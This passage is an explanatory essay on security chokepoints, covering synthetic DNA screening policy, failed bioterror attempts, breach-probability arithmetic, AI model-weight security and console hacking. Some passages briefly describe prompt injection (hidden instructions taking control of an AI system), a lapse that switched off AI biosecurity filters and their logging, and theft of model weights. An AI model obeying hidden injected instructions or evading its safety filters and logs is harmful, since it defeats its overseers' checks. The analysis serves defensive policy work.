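Counting the stock in a laboratory freezer gives little protection against theft, because living cells multiply. Someone could take a trace too small to change the count and grow more elsewhere. The kinds of incubator and fermenter that a weapons programme would use are also common in universities, hospitals and drug companies, and brewers use some of them too.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors like the IAEA's. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for about two decades, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. It would have been difficult to disguise a nuclear programme of that size as medical research.

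The most promising chokepoint is synthetic DNA. Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA often order it from a company. The company can compare the order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, keep a record and report anything suspicious. Companies began doing this together in 2009, when they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts that they did so before the American government had issued any guidance for DNA synthesis companies.

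On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a much stricter national policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

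The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Phoenix and Treder had a similar restriction in mind for the home nanofactory.

The policy's main gap is that it works through federal funding, so it doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who don't take that funding. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip it. A later president could also rewrite the policy. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules.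 The House also has a bipartisan bill, but Congress has passed neither.

Biosecurity experts have welcomed the new policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He was unsure whether NIST would get the money for all the work it has to do in a short time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out the many synthesisers that laboratories already own. She added that synthetic DNA is only one way to alter an organism.

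Rules elsewhere are mostly weaker. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* sets out good practice but is not law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers. This would work less well for suppliers without American customers.

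Monrad, Janika and Tessa, who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set a 2030 goal in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that more than 80 per cent of DNA providers screen both orders and customers. They also want 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and they want to make it hard for a bad actor to find out which ones would let an order through. These goals would still leave some suppliers outside the system. One careless DNA company may be enough to supply a bad actor, whereas a bomb maker can find hardly anyone who sells enriched uranium.

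### Skills that written instructions leave out

Biological attacks are still harder to carry out than the spread of equipment and information suggests. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that expected the end of the world, had plenty of money, university-trained scientists and several years with little interference from the police. From 1990 it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria, but as far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. In 1993 members sprayed a liquid containing bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building for several days. Scientists who later examined a sample found that the bacteria were a harmless strain.

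Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security. They found that the sect had done better with chemical weapons than with biological ones, and stressed that a lack of tacit knowledge contributed to its failures. Members could read the scientific literature but often lacked the experience to tell when something had gone wrong or why. Its leaders also chose people more for loyalty than for skill. Other groups might choose better, so Aum's failures don't prove that every amateur group would fail.

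The need for tacit knowledge gives no protection against someone who already has it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the few people the government had trusted to work with anthrax.

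AI might supply some of the missing skill, because a novice can ask a chatbot for advice while working. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. All of them could use the internet, but only one group, of 77 people, could also use AI. That group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks, three of which together stood in for the work of producing a virus.

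Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed those three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent without it. People with AI also usually got further through the steps of the other tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have somewhat reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

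Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since someone who has never handled cells may learn more from watching a person do it than from reading an explanation. The models also gave wrong advice about which materials to use, and novices would have had trouble recognizing the mistakes.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to carry a single project from start to finish. AI has improved a lot since then, so the trial is a useful baseline for mid-2025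 but a poor estimate of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

### Do people simply switch methods?

A chokepoint would be worth much less if everyone it stopped found another way to do the same harm. Criminologists call this displacement, and they have looked for it mostly in ordinary crime. In 1994, René Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and found no sign of displacement in 22 of them. He found some in the other 33, but it did not cancel out the whole benefit in any of them.

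In a larger review in 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers examined 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier, such as locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 separate checks for displacement, or crime moving elsewhere. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure had not covered. In the thirteen studies with enough data to compare the two, displacement tended to be smaller than the overall benefit.

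One likely reason is that switching to a second method takes effort, and many offenders chose the first only because it was easy. A control's effect also depends on how much it covers. West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971. Thefts of new cars fell, but thieves turned to older ones, so total thefts changed much less at first. The American DNA policy has a similar weakness because it does not cover some buyers and sellers.

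These reviews are good evidence against the claim that controls merely move harm around, but they mainly concern burglars, car thieves and vandals. Determined attackers may be more willing to switch methods. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings, but that assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. After Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, the group put more effort into nerve gas, which it used in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The two attacks killed more than twenty people, far fewer than a successful biological attack might have.

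## Can breaches of strong security be expected to stay rare?

Strong security makes each attempt to break in unlikely to succeed, but a breach can still become likely if people keep trying. How likely depends on two numbers: p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and n, the number of attempts. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case somebody gets in, so:

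chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose people attack a well-guarded store 1,000 times a year, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one breach is about 10 per cent in the first year and 63 per cent over ten years. Such stores would average one breach each over ten years, but some would have two or three and others none, so the chance of a breach is below 100 per cent. To reduce the ten-year chance to 1 per cent, the owner would need security that only one attempt in a million would defeat.

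Attackers will also differ in skill. Suppose that 900 of each year's attempts are casual, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and the other 100 come from determined attackers, each with a 91 in 100,000 chance. The total risk is the same as before, but determined attackers account for 91 per cent of it. The table shows how different measures would change the risk over ten years.

| Measure | Attempts in ten years | Average number of breaches | Chance of at least one |
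|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 casual, 1,000 determined | 1.00 | 63% |
| Divert every casual attempt | 1,000 determined | 0.91 | 60% |
| Divert half of the determined attempts | 9,000 casual, 500 determined | 0.55 | 42% |
| Halve everyone's chance of success | 9,000 casual, 1,000 determined | 0.50 | 39% |

The number of people an outlet attracts is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. Diverting every casual attempt removes nine-tenths of the attempts but hardly changes the risk. Diverting half of the determined ones removes only a twentieth of the attempts but cuts the risk by a third, almost as much as a lock that is twice as good. This example uses invented figures, with a determined attempt 91 times as likely to succeed as a casual one. If skill made less difference, diverting casual attempts would reduce the risk more.

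### Where the formula misleads

The formula treats attempts as independent, but people who attack the same lock all face the same design. Suppose a lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw and is otherwise perfect. Any single attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, as before. But the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is also 1 in 10,000, because they all depend on the same flaw. If the flaw exists, all thousand succeed. When attempts share a weakness, the chance of any breach is lower than the formula predicts, but many breaches can happen at once.

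A single flaw in widely used software can expose many computers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the example of WannaCry, a malicious program that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Governments spend heavily on finding such flaws because they can use one against many targets, at little extra cost per target.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises p, while defenders repair the weaknesses they find, which lowers it. For the store with a 10 per cent risk in its first year, the chance of at least one breach passes 50 per cent after three years and 95 per cent after five if p doubles every year. If p halves every year, the chance is about 18 per cent after ten years and hardly rises after that, because each year adds half as much risk as the one before. The best reason to think that breaches can stay rare is that a defender who improves fast enough may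 hold out indefinitely, even though somebody would eventually get in if p stayed fixed and the attempts never stopped.

Security fixes help only where someone installs them. RAND describes criminals who attacked computers from 2015 to 2018 using flaws identified between 2010 and 2012, which still worked because the owners had not updated their software. A breach at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

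Some breaches are never detected or never made public, which makes p look lower than it is. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The most capable intruders usually stay in a system for years before anyone finds them.

Defenders can also lose the ability to tell whether a breach has occurred. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes such a case at the AI company Anthropic. For eleven months, the company's filters against dangerous biological requests were off for about 50,000 outside workers who gave feedback on its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so Anthropic would have had trouble noticing misuse during that time. It later searched the conversations it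 had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

### What a clean record can prove

A store that nobody has ever broken into may still be fairly easy to break into. By the statistical rule of three, if n independent attempts have all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence. If the chance were 3/n, all n attempts would fail about 5 per cent of the time. A higher chance would make n failures in a row too unlikely to accept by that standard.

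After 1,000 failed attempts, p could be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the next thousand attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing a breach. Ten years without a breach, or 10,000 failed attempts, lower the limit to 3 in 10,000, which still allows a 26 per cent chance of a breach in the eleventh year. To show from the record alone that at most one attempt in a million succeeds, an owner would need about three million failures. The true p may be far below these limits, but showing that would take other evidence, such as a careful study of the lock.

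Undetected breaches further weaken the evidence from a clean record. If guards notice only half of all successful break-ins, the limit doubles to 6/n. Official counts of nuclear thefts have this problem too. A clean record is also weaker evidence when the attempts are alike, because a thousand people who try the same trick test a lock little better than one person does.

Also, n is the number of attempts, not the number of years. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, found that copy protection typically lasted for months or years. But most of it protected material that few people wanted to copy. The one system protecting something valuable was DVD encryption, which failed soon after home computers and internet connections became good enough to handle films. Similarly, a game console that nobody breaks into for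 four years may have excellent security, or its owners may have had little reason to try.

The absence of known breaches is better evidence of security when many people would have profited from a breach. According to the same commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company applies this reasoning to prompt injection, in which someone takes control of an AI system by hiding instructions in text it will read. The company argues that anyone who could do this reliably would get free use of other people's AI systems, yet no large scheme of this kind seems to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence that such a scheme is hard to run, though anyone who managed it would probably keep quiet.

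### What one breach can do

Even a rare breach can be disastrous if the owner cannot undo it. A stolen login to a hosted AI model works only until the owner cancels it. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a misused access key to its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, although the model had been accessible for about two weeks. The average number of breaches and their length are good measures of risk when the owner can revoke access, but the chance of at least one breach matters more for a hazard that can be copied.

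DVDs are the best-known example of protection that failed everywhere at once. The film industry encrypted the discs so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, software that removed the encryption. Biddle and colleagues describe how it spread around the world on websites, in discussion groups and on T-shirts, although American law had made it a crime to develop such tools. The industry couldn't change the discs it had already sold, and discs with new encryption would not have played on existing machines.

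Biddle and colleagues called this weakness "break-once, break everywhere" because what someone learns by defeating one player works against all the others. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from internet services to friends handing over discs. They assumed that a few people will manage to make an unprotected copy of anything sold widely enough, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections will link those people. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a commentary on the paper, concluded that copy protection would have to be perfect where people share files, because a single unprotected copy can supply everyone who wants one.

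Biddle and colleagues were less fatalistic about how copies spread. If people could share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection would work very well, because someone in each group would have to break it again. Legal action had already closed central music servers and Napster, the service that made file sharing popular. But the paper predicted that sharing among friends would continue, because most people belong to several groups and a few enthusiasts would carry popular files from one to another.

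A stolen weapon design might spread more slowly than a hit film, because fewer people want it and the police would pursue it harder. But even slow spread could be dangerous, because one copy may be enough for a massacre if it reaches the wrong person, whereas each copy of a film may lose the film company one sale. DVDs are therefore a poor guide to how good security has to be. They sold far better than the industry had expected despite the breach, since a business can do well even when some people copy its products.

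Designers can sometimes limit the damage from a single breach. Satellite television companies sent the same decryption key to many homes, sometimes millions, so one leaked key could serve all of them. Cable companies could more cheaply use different keys for smaller groups of customers, and Biddle and colleagues judged cable systems safer because the possible loss grows with the number of people who share a key. Providers also changed their keys every few seconds. Such measures would help less with a nanofactory, since one unrestricted machine could copy itself.

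Biddle and colleagues wrote about goods that companies sell to millions of anonymous customers, and left out military and industrial secrets. Their argument therefore applies better to a nanofactory in every home than to a file on guarded computers. An owner who keeps the only copy of a file can control who has access to it, watch what they do and repair weaknesses before many people have studied them.

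### How well AI companies guard their models

An AI model is largely a file of this guarded kind. It contains the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. RAND gives a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the training cost and could use the model with almost no restrictions. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024.

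The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so their owner can make theft somewhat harder by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. At a million bits per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to transfer. Anthropic already uses such limits. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how useful they are, because a model's ordinary answers also have to leave through a connection. Some thought the limits would prevent theft with little inconvenience, while others expected them to fail and also disrupt legitimate use.

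RAND interviewed more than thirty experts to estimate which of 38 attack methods would be feasible for different kinds of attacker. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system must withstand.

| Security level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
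| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Even level 4 does not guarantee that breaches will be rare. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and it warns that many operations are more likely to produce a success. It also estimates that the organisations in the fourth row can mount more than a hundred operations a year. If one organisation aimed a hundred operations at a system that had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of at least one theft would be about 63 per cent. No organisation is likely to direct a whole year's operations at one company, but several might each try a few times.

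RAND's security levels are meant to reduce p by adding independent layers: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer independently stopped nine attacks in ten, two layers would let through one attack in a hundred, four would let through one in 10,000, and eight would let through one in 100 million. Real layers are seldom that independent. An employee with the right access may pass several at once, and RAND points out that a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere can defeat otherwise thorough protection.

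RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its safeguards were meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown flaws. The company added that no leading developer, itself included, met the standard needed to stop those attackers.

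Outside assessments are similar. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). That is a fair reason to doubt the exact score, but Anthropic concedes the main point in its own report. Both companies have also recruited from American intelligence agencies because they know that states are interested in them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

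Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at level 4 for the whole industry once AI models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It makes a similar recommendation for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations alone, because it fears that less careful developers would overtake a company that stopped to improve its security. It adds that companies bound by a credible, enforced safety agreement would not have to treat one another as likely thieves. Such an agreement would reduce the number of determined attackers, but it would not strengthen any company's defenses.

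The August risk report gives three reasons to expect more danger from theft. AI companies keep adding data centres, some less secure than others, and attackers' abilities may improve faster than defences. Both developments raise p in the formula. The companies are also closing other ways to obtain a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully and making it harder to train a rival model on their model's answers. This makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive, so n may rise as well.

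### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI that finds software flaws can raise an attacker's p, and it can raise n by letting the same person try more targets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had revealed very real risks to cybersecurity. Attackers don't always need a model that powerful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking operations. In all but one, which involved copying a model's abilities, the offenders used models less capable than Mythos. These are only the cases Anthropic noticed on its own service, so we can't tell from them how common such attacks are.

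Defenders can use the same skill. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports on a September 2026 break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme, which lets a company learn of its flaws from people willing to report them. Repairing a flaw found this way lowers p.

Giving attackers and defenders better tools may weaken security at first and strengthen it later. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search it separately with equally good AI. If each finds ten flaws at random, the attacker will have about nine that the defender has missed. That number rises to about 25 if each finds 50, then falls to about nine if each finds 90 and about one if each finds 99.

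This assumes that the defender's repairs reach everyone immediately. For people who never install them, every flaw the attacker finds still works, so the number rises from 10 to 50 to 90 and then 99. The effect of AI on p depends heavily on how quickly people repair their systems. The owner of a hosted service can fix it once for every customer, while the makers of old medical equipment may have no practical way to reach the machines they have sold. A defender also has an advantage if it can use a new model before attackers can, because it can search for flaws first.

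Encryption may be the largest test of this so far. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal recounts. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and five other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to switch as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. If organisations switch before attackers make the same discoveries, AI will have helped the defenders. But according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and new encryption cannot protect information they have already collected.

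## Does giving skilled people another outlet reduce break-ins?

According to the outlet hypothesis, some people attack a barrier because they want to tinker with what is behind it, and they stop if someone lets them tinker. An outlet should reduce attempts by curious people but not by thieves or states, and removing it should bring the curious people back. Craver's programme for nanofactory hackers depended on this idea. Game consoles allow a rough test, because nearly all are locked but only some makers have let owners run their own software.

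Companies lock their consoles to prevent piracy. They sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back from games, so piracy can threaten a company's survival, as 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) explains. A locked console runs only software its maker has approved. This also shuts out owners who want to run Linux, a free operating system, or homebrew, software that hobbyists write without the maker's permission. Pirates and hobbyists face the same lock, so a hobbyist who breaks it and publishes the method often helps the pirates too.

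Hobbyists are a small share of console owners but still a lot of people. The hacker group fail0verflow broke into Nintendo's Wii and released a program for starting homebrew on it. *Console Hacking 2010*, by four of the group's members (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), reports that the program had a million users when Nintendo had sold about 73 million consoles.

### The PlayStation 3 with and without Linux

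*17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, on xboxdevwiki, contains an early version of the hypothesis. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, so open-source programmers left that console alone. Microsoft's first Xbox had no such support, and open-source programmers, homebrew developers and pirates all attacked it. The Xbox was hacked first, though the article acknowledges that it may also have had the weakest security.

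Michael Steil, a programmer who followed console hacking, generalized the argument in 2007, claiming that "Linux is inevitable": either a company supports Linux on its machine or hackers break the machine to run it. In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil (2010) listed how long various devices had lasted before people hacked them, and why they did it. The table gives his figures for six consoles and what each maker allowed.

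| Console | Outlet the maker allowed | Time from launch to break | Purpose of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | Linux | Not given | Piracy |
| Xbox | None | 4 months | Linux and homebrew |
| GameCube | None | 12 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | Simple home-made games | 12 months | Linux and homebrew |
| Wii | None | 1 month | Linux |
| PlayStation 3 | Linux, until 2009–10 | 4 years | Piracy and homebrew |

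Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let owners install Linux but kept it from making full use of the graphics chip. Some hobbyists found a way around that restriction and Sony closed it, but hardly anyone went further. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS. George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone, then started work on the console. By January 2010 he had got into a protected part of its software, though nobody could do much with that access.

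On 1 April 2010 Sony removed OtherOS from the older consoles as well, through an update that owners had to install if they wanted to keep playing online. In August an Australian company announced a device that let the console run copied games. That December fail0verflow showed much deeper flaws at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. A few days later Hotz published a key that could make any program look as if Sony had approved it. He also invited console makers to contact him if they wanted their next machine to be secure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow.

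The group had its own explanation for the four quiet years. In the Chaos Communication Congress talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), one member said he was pretty sure that OtherOS had worked as a deterrent, because "people could already run codes so why break it?" He said the people who used OtherOS were the hackers, so removing it annoyed the people who could break the console. Steil, speaking at the same talk, proposed counting from Sony's release of the slim model. By that count the PlayStation 3 lasted 12 months, the same as the Xbox 360, which had similar security. He warned that correlation is not causation, but his article still ventured that nobody would ever have hacked the PlayStation 3 with OtherOS in place.

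The best support for the hypothesis is how bad the console's security turned out to be. Fail0verflow found, for instance, that an owner could get the PlayStation 3 to decrypt any part of its own hard disk. Security that weak probably lasted four years because few skilled people were trying to break it. Steil also offered his explanation in 2007, before Sony withdrew OtherOS, so he wasn't just fitting a story to the outcome. But the console had then been on sale for only a year, no longer than the Xbox 360 had lasted before someone got Linux running on it.

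The Australian device is harder to fit into this account. Steil admitted that it was the first time a company had broken a console before the hobbyists did, and the first time that piracy seemed to be a main motive. Several readers commented that nobody could have developed such a product in the four months after April. If they were right, its makers started while most owners still had Linux. That doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which doesn't claim that an outlet stops people who want money. But pirates might then have broken the console in 2010 even if Sony had kept Linux. Piracy may also have started late because the games came on Blu-ray discs, which few people could copy cheaply in 2006.

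One commenter pointed out that Hotz had used OtherOS to find his way in, so the outlet that kept most hackers content also helped him break in.

Steil's list probably overstates how often hobbyists are responsible. It leaves out the 2006 break of the Xbox 360's disc drive, which let people play copied games but not homebrew. Stated motives are also unreliable, because a hacker who says he wanted Linux has a better legal defence than one who says he wanted free games. A commenter who claimed to have written such a hack said he did it for piracy and built in some obstacles to piracy only to protect himself.

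### Developer Mode on the Xbox One

Some of the hackers who broke the Xbox 360 told Microsoft in 2007 that locking out hobbyists' code would never work, and they came away believing that the company had listened, according to a post on bunniestudios, the blog of the hardware hacker Andrew Huang. In March 2016 Microsoft announced Developer Mode for the Xbox One, which lets owners run home-made software on an ordinary console. They can't play shop-bought games until they switch back, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. This gives hobbyists most of what they want without helping pirates.

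Phil Spencer, the head of Xbox, publicly presented Developer Mode as a way to help every developer reach a large television audience, a reason unrelated to security (SiliconANGLE, 2016). A Hacker News commenter recalled a Microsoft developer calling it a deliberate deterrent, which is plausible but second-hand.

In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen attributed the console's security to its hardware and software, describing a specially built processor and a design that trusted nothing outside it, not even the console's own memory. 3mdeb adds that Microsoft wanted any attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so a pirate would save money by buying the games. Unlike an outlet, that expense deters thieves, but it wouldn't stop someone who enjoys breaking in.

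The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware defences until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a complete break at a conference. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that the flaw is in the silicon, so Microsoft can't repair consoles it has already sold, and that anyone who exploits it can run any software and decrypt games. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the technique as limited to the original model and too complicated for wide use, so the damage is likely to be small.

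Twelve years is far longer than any console in Steil's list lasted, but Developer Mode can't explain all of the difference. It arrived more than two years after the launch, when the console had already outlasted everything in the list except the PlayStation 3. Microsoft had promised something similar in 2013, so some hobbyists may have been prepared to wait, but the hardware seems the likelier explanation for those early years.

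Another possibility is that hardly anyone cared about breaking into the Xbox One. As another Hacker News commenter argued, most of its games also ran on a PC, often better, so pirates and cheats could use a PC instead. So could anyone who wanted to run Linux.

Sony's PlayStation 4 is the natural comparison. It came out in the same month and had no replacement for OtherOS, and its security held up less well. The group fail0verflow had called it a glorified PC and not very interesting, but had Linux running on it by the end of 2015. The group's *Console Hacking 2015* gives "hacking consoles is fun after all" as part of the reason. Chen said in 2019 that the PlayStation 4 had also held for almost six years, but by 2018 people were playing pirated games on some of the consoles. The comparison fits the outlet hypothesis, but it fits the other explanations just as well, because the PlayStation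 4 also had different security, more exclusive games, and about twice as many owners.

Gaasedelen's success poses a different problem for the hypothesis, because he could have run his own software on an Xbox One for ten years without breaking anything. The summary of his talk, reproduced in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One*, calls the part he attacked "a legendary security core", which suggests that its reputation was much of what attracted him. Permission to tinker satisfies someone who wants to use the machine, but it offers much less to someone who wants to solve the hardest puzzle in the field. The hobbyists who broke the Xbox 360 also had a limited outlet, since Microsoft had let subscribers write simple games for it from late 2006, but they wanted to run Linux.

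### Police adverts for would-be attackers

Researchers have better numbers on a less skilled group, people who pay for denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or someone's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters carry them out, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of the customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal.

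In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured what happened next by counting weekly attacks on victims in each country, using five years of records from decoy computers that attackers had tried to use. They mainly compared Britain with the United States, because British and American customers use many of the same forums but the adverts appeared only in Britain.

With attacks in each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the slope during 2017 was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8 while the British slope fell to −0.1. If the British slope had risen by the same amount as the American one, it would have been about 4.7. Attacks kept rising in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia until police shut down a large booter in April 2018. The British figures stayed flat until August, then jumped and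 began to grow again. Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2020) that the campaign had cost the NCA less than £10,000.

The result is impressive for the price, but the adverts weren't the only thing that changed. On 19 December 2017 a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in another big booter, and attacks on Britain fell by about 20 per cent for three weeks, with no clear fall in the United States. A three-week dip can't explain six flat months, but it makes the campaign's early effect harder to measure. The records also give the victims' locations but not the attackers'. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) cites data from one booter in which 731 of 1,521 attacks on the Netherlands, or 48 per cent, came from inside the country. If Britain was similar, about half of the attacks on British victims came from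 people abroad who couldn't have seen the adverts.

Moneva and Leukfeldt ran a larger test, covering seven advertising campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022, with Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain for comparison. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in countries without adverts from the change in countries with them, so that anything affecting all of Europe cancels out. The results were mixed across about two million attacks, and Moneva and Leukfeldt concluded that the campaigns were not clearly effective in the short term. The campaigns differed a little from country to country, and Google stopped the Norwegian one early over an alleged breach of its rules. Still, twelve countries are a better basis for a conclusion than two, so other police forces now seem less able to count on repeating the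 British result.

The outlet may also explain little of the British result. People who clicked on an advert reached a page that listed legal ways to use an interest in computers. In January 2018 Google showed the adverts about 12,700 times and people clicked 517 times. Nearly everyone else saw only the warning. If the adverts worked, they probably worked mostly by frightening people.

In the same records, attacks worldwide fell by about a third for ten weeks after the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web addresses in December 2018. Attacks also fell by about 30 per cent for 13 weeks after the forum HackForums closed its market for booters in October 2016. Enforcement therefore caused a larger drop than the adverts did, but customers found other booters, and one that the FBI had closed came back under a similar name.

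### Guiding young offenders into legal work

Some police forces offer an outlet in person. The NCA's Cyber Choices programme combines adverts with home visits and workshops for young people who have bought attack tools or services. In the Netherlands, the police and the Ministry of Justice run Hack_Right, which tries to keep young hackers from reoffending and directs their skills towards legal work. Such work may suit them. The NCA reported in 2017 that the young offenders it had studied cared less about money than about completing a challenge and impressing their friends, and a security job can provide both.

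Good evidence on whether the schemes work is harder to find. Schiks and colleagues evaluated Hack_Right qualitatively, which can show how a scheme runs but not how many participants would have stopped offending without it. Moneva and Leukfeldt wrote in 2023 that rigorous evaluations of cybercrime prevention were scarce, and warned that a badly designed effort could encourage crime.

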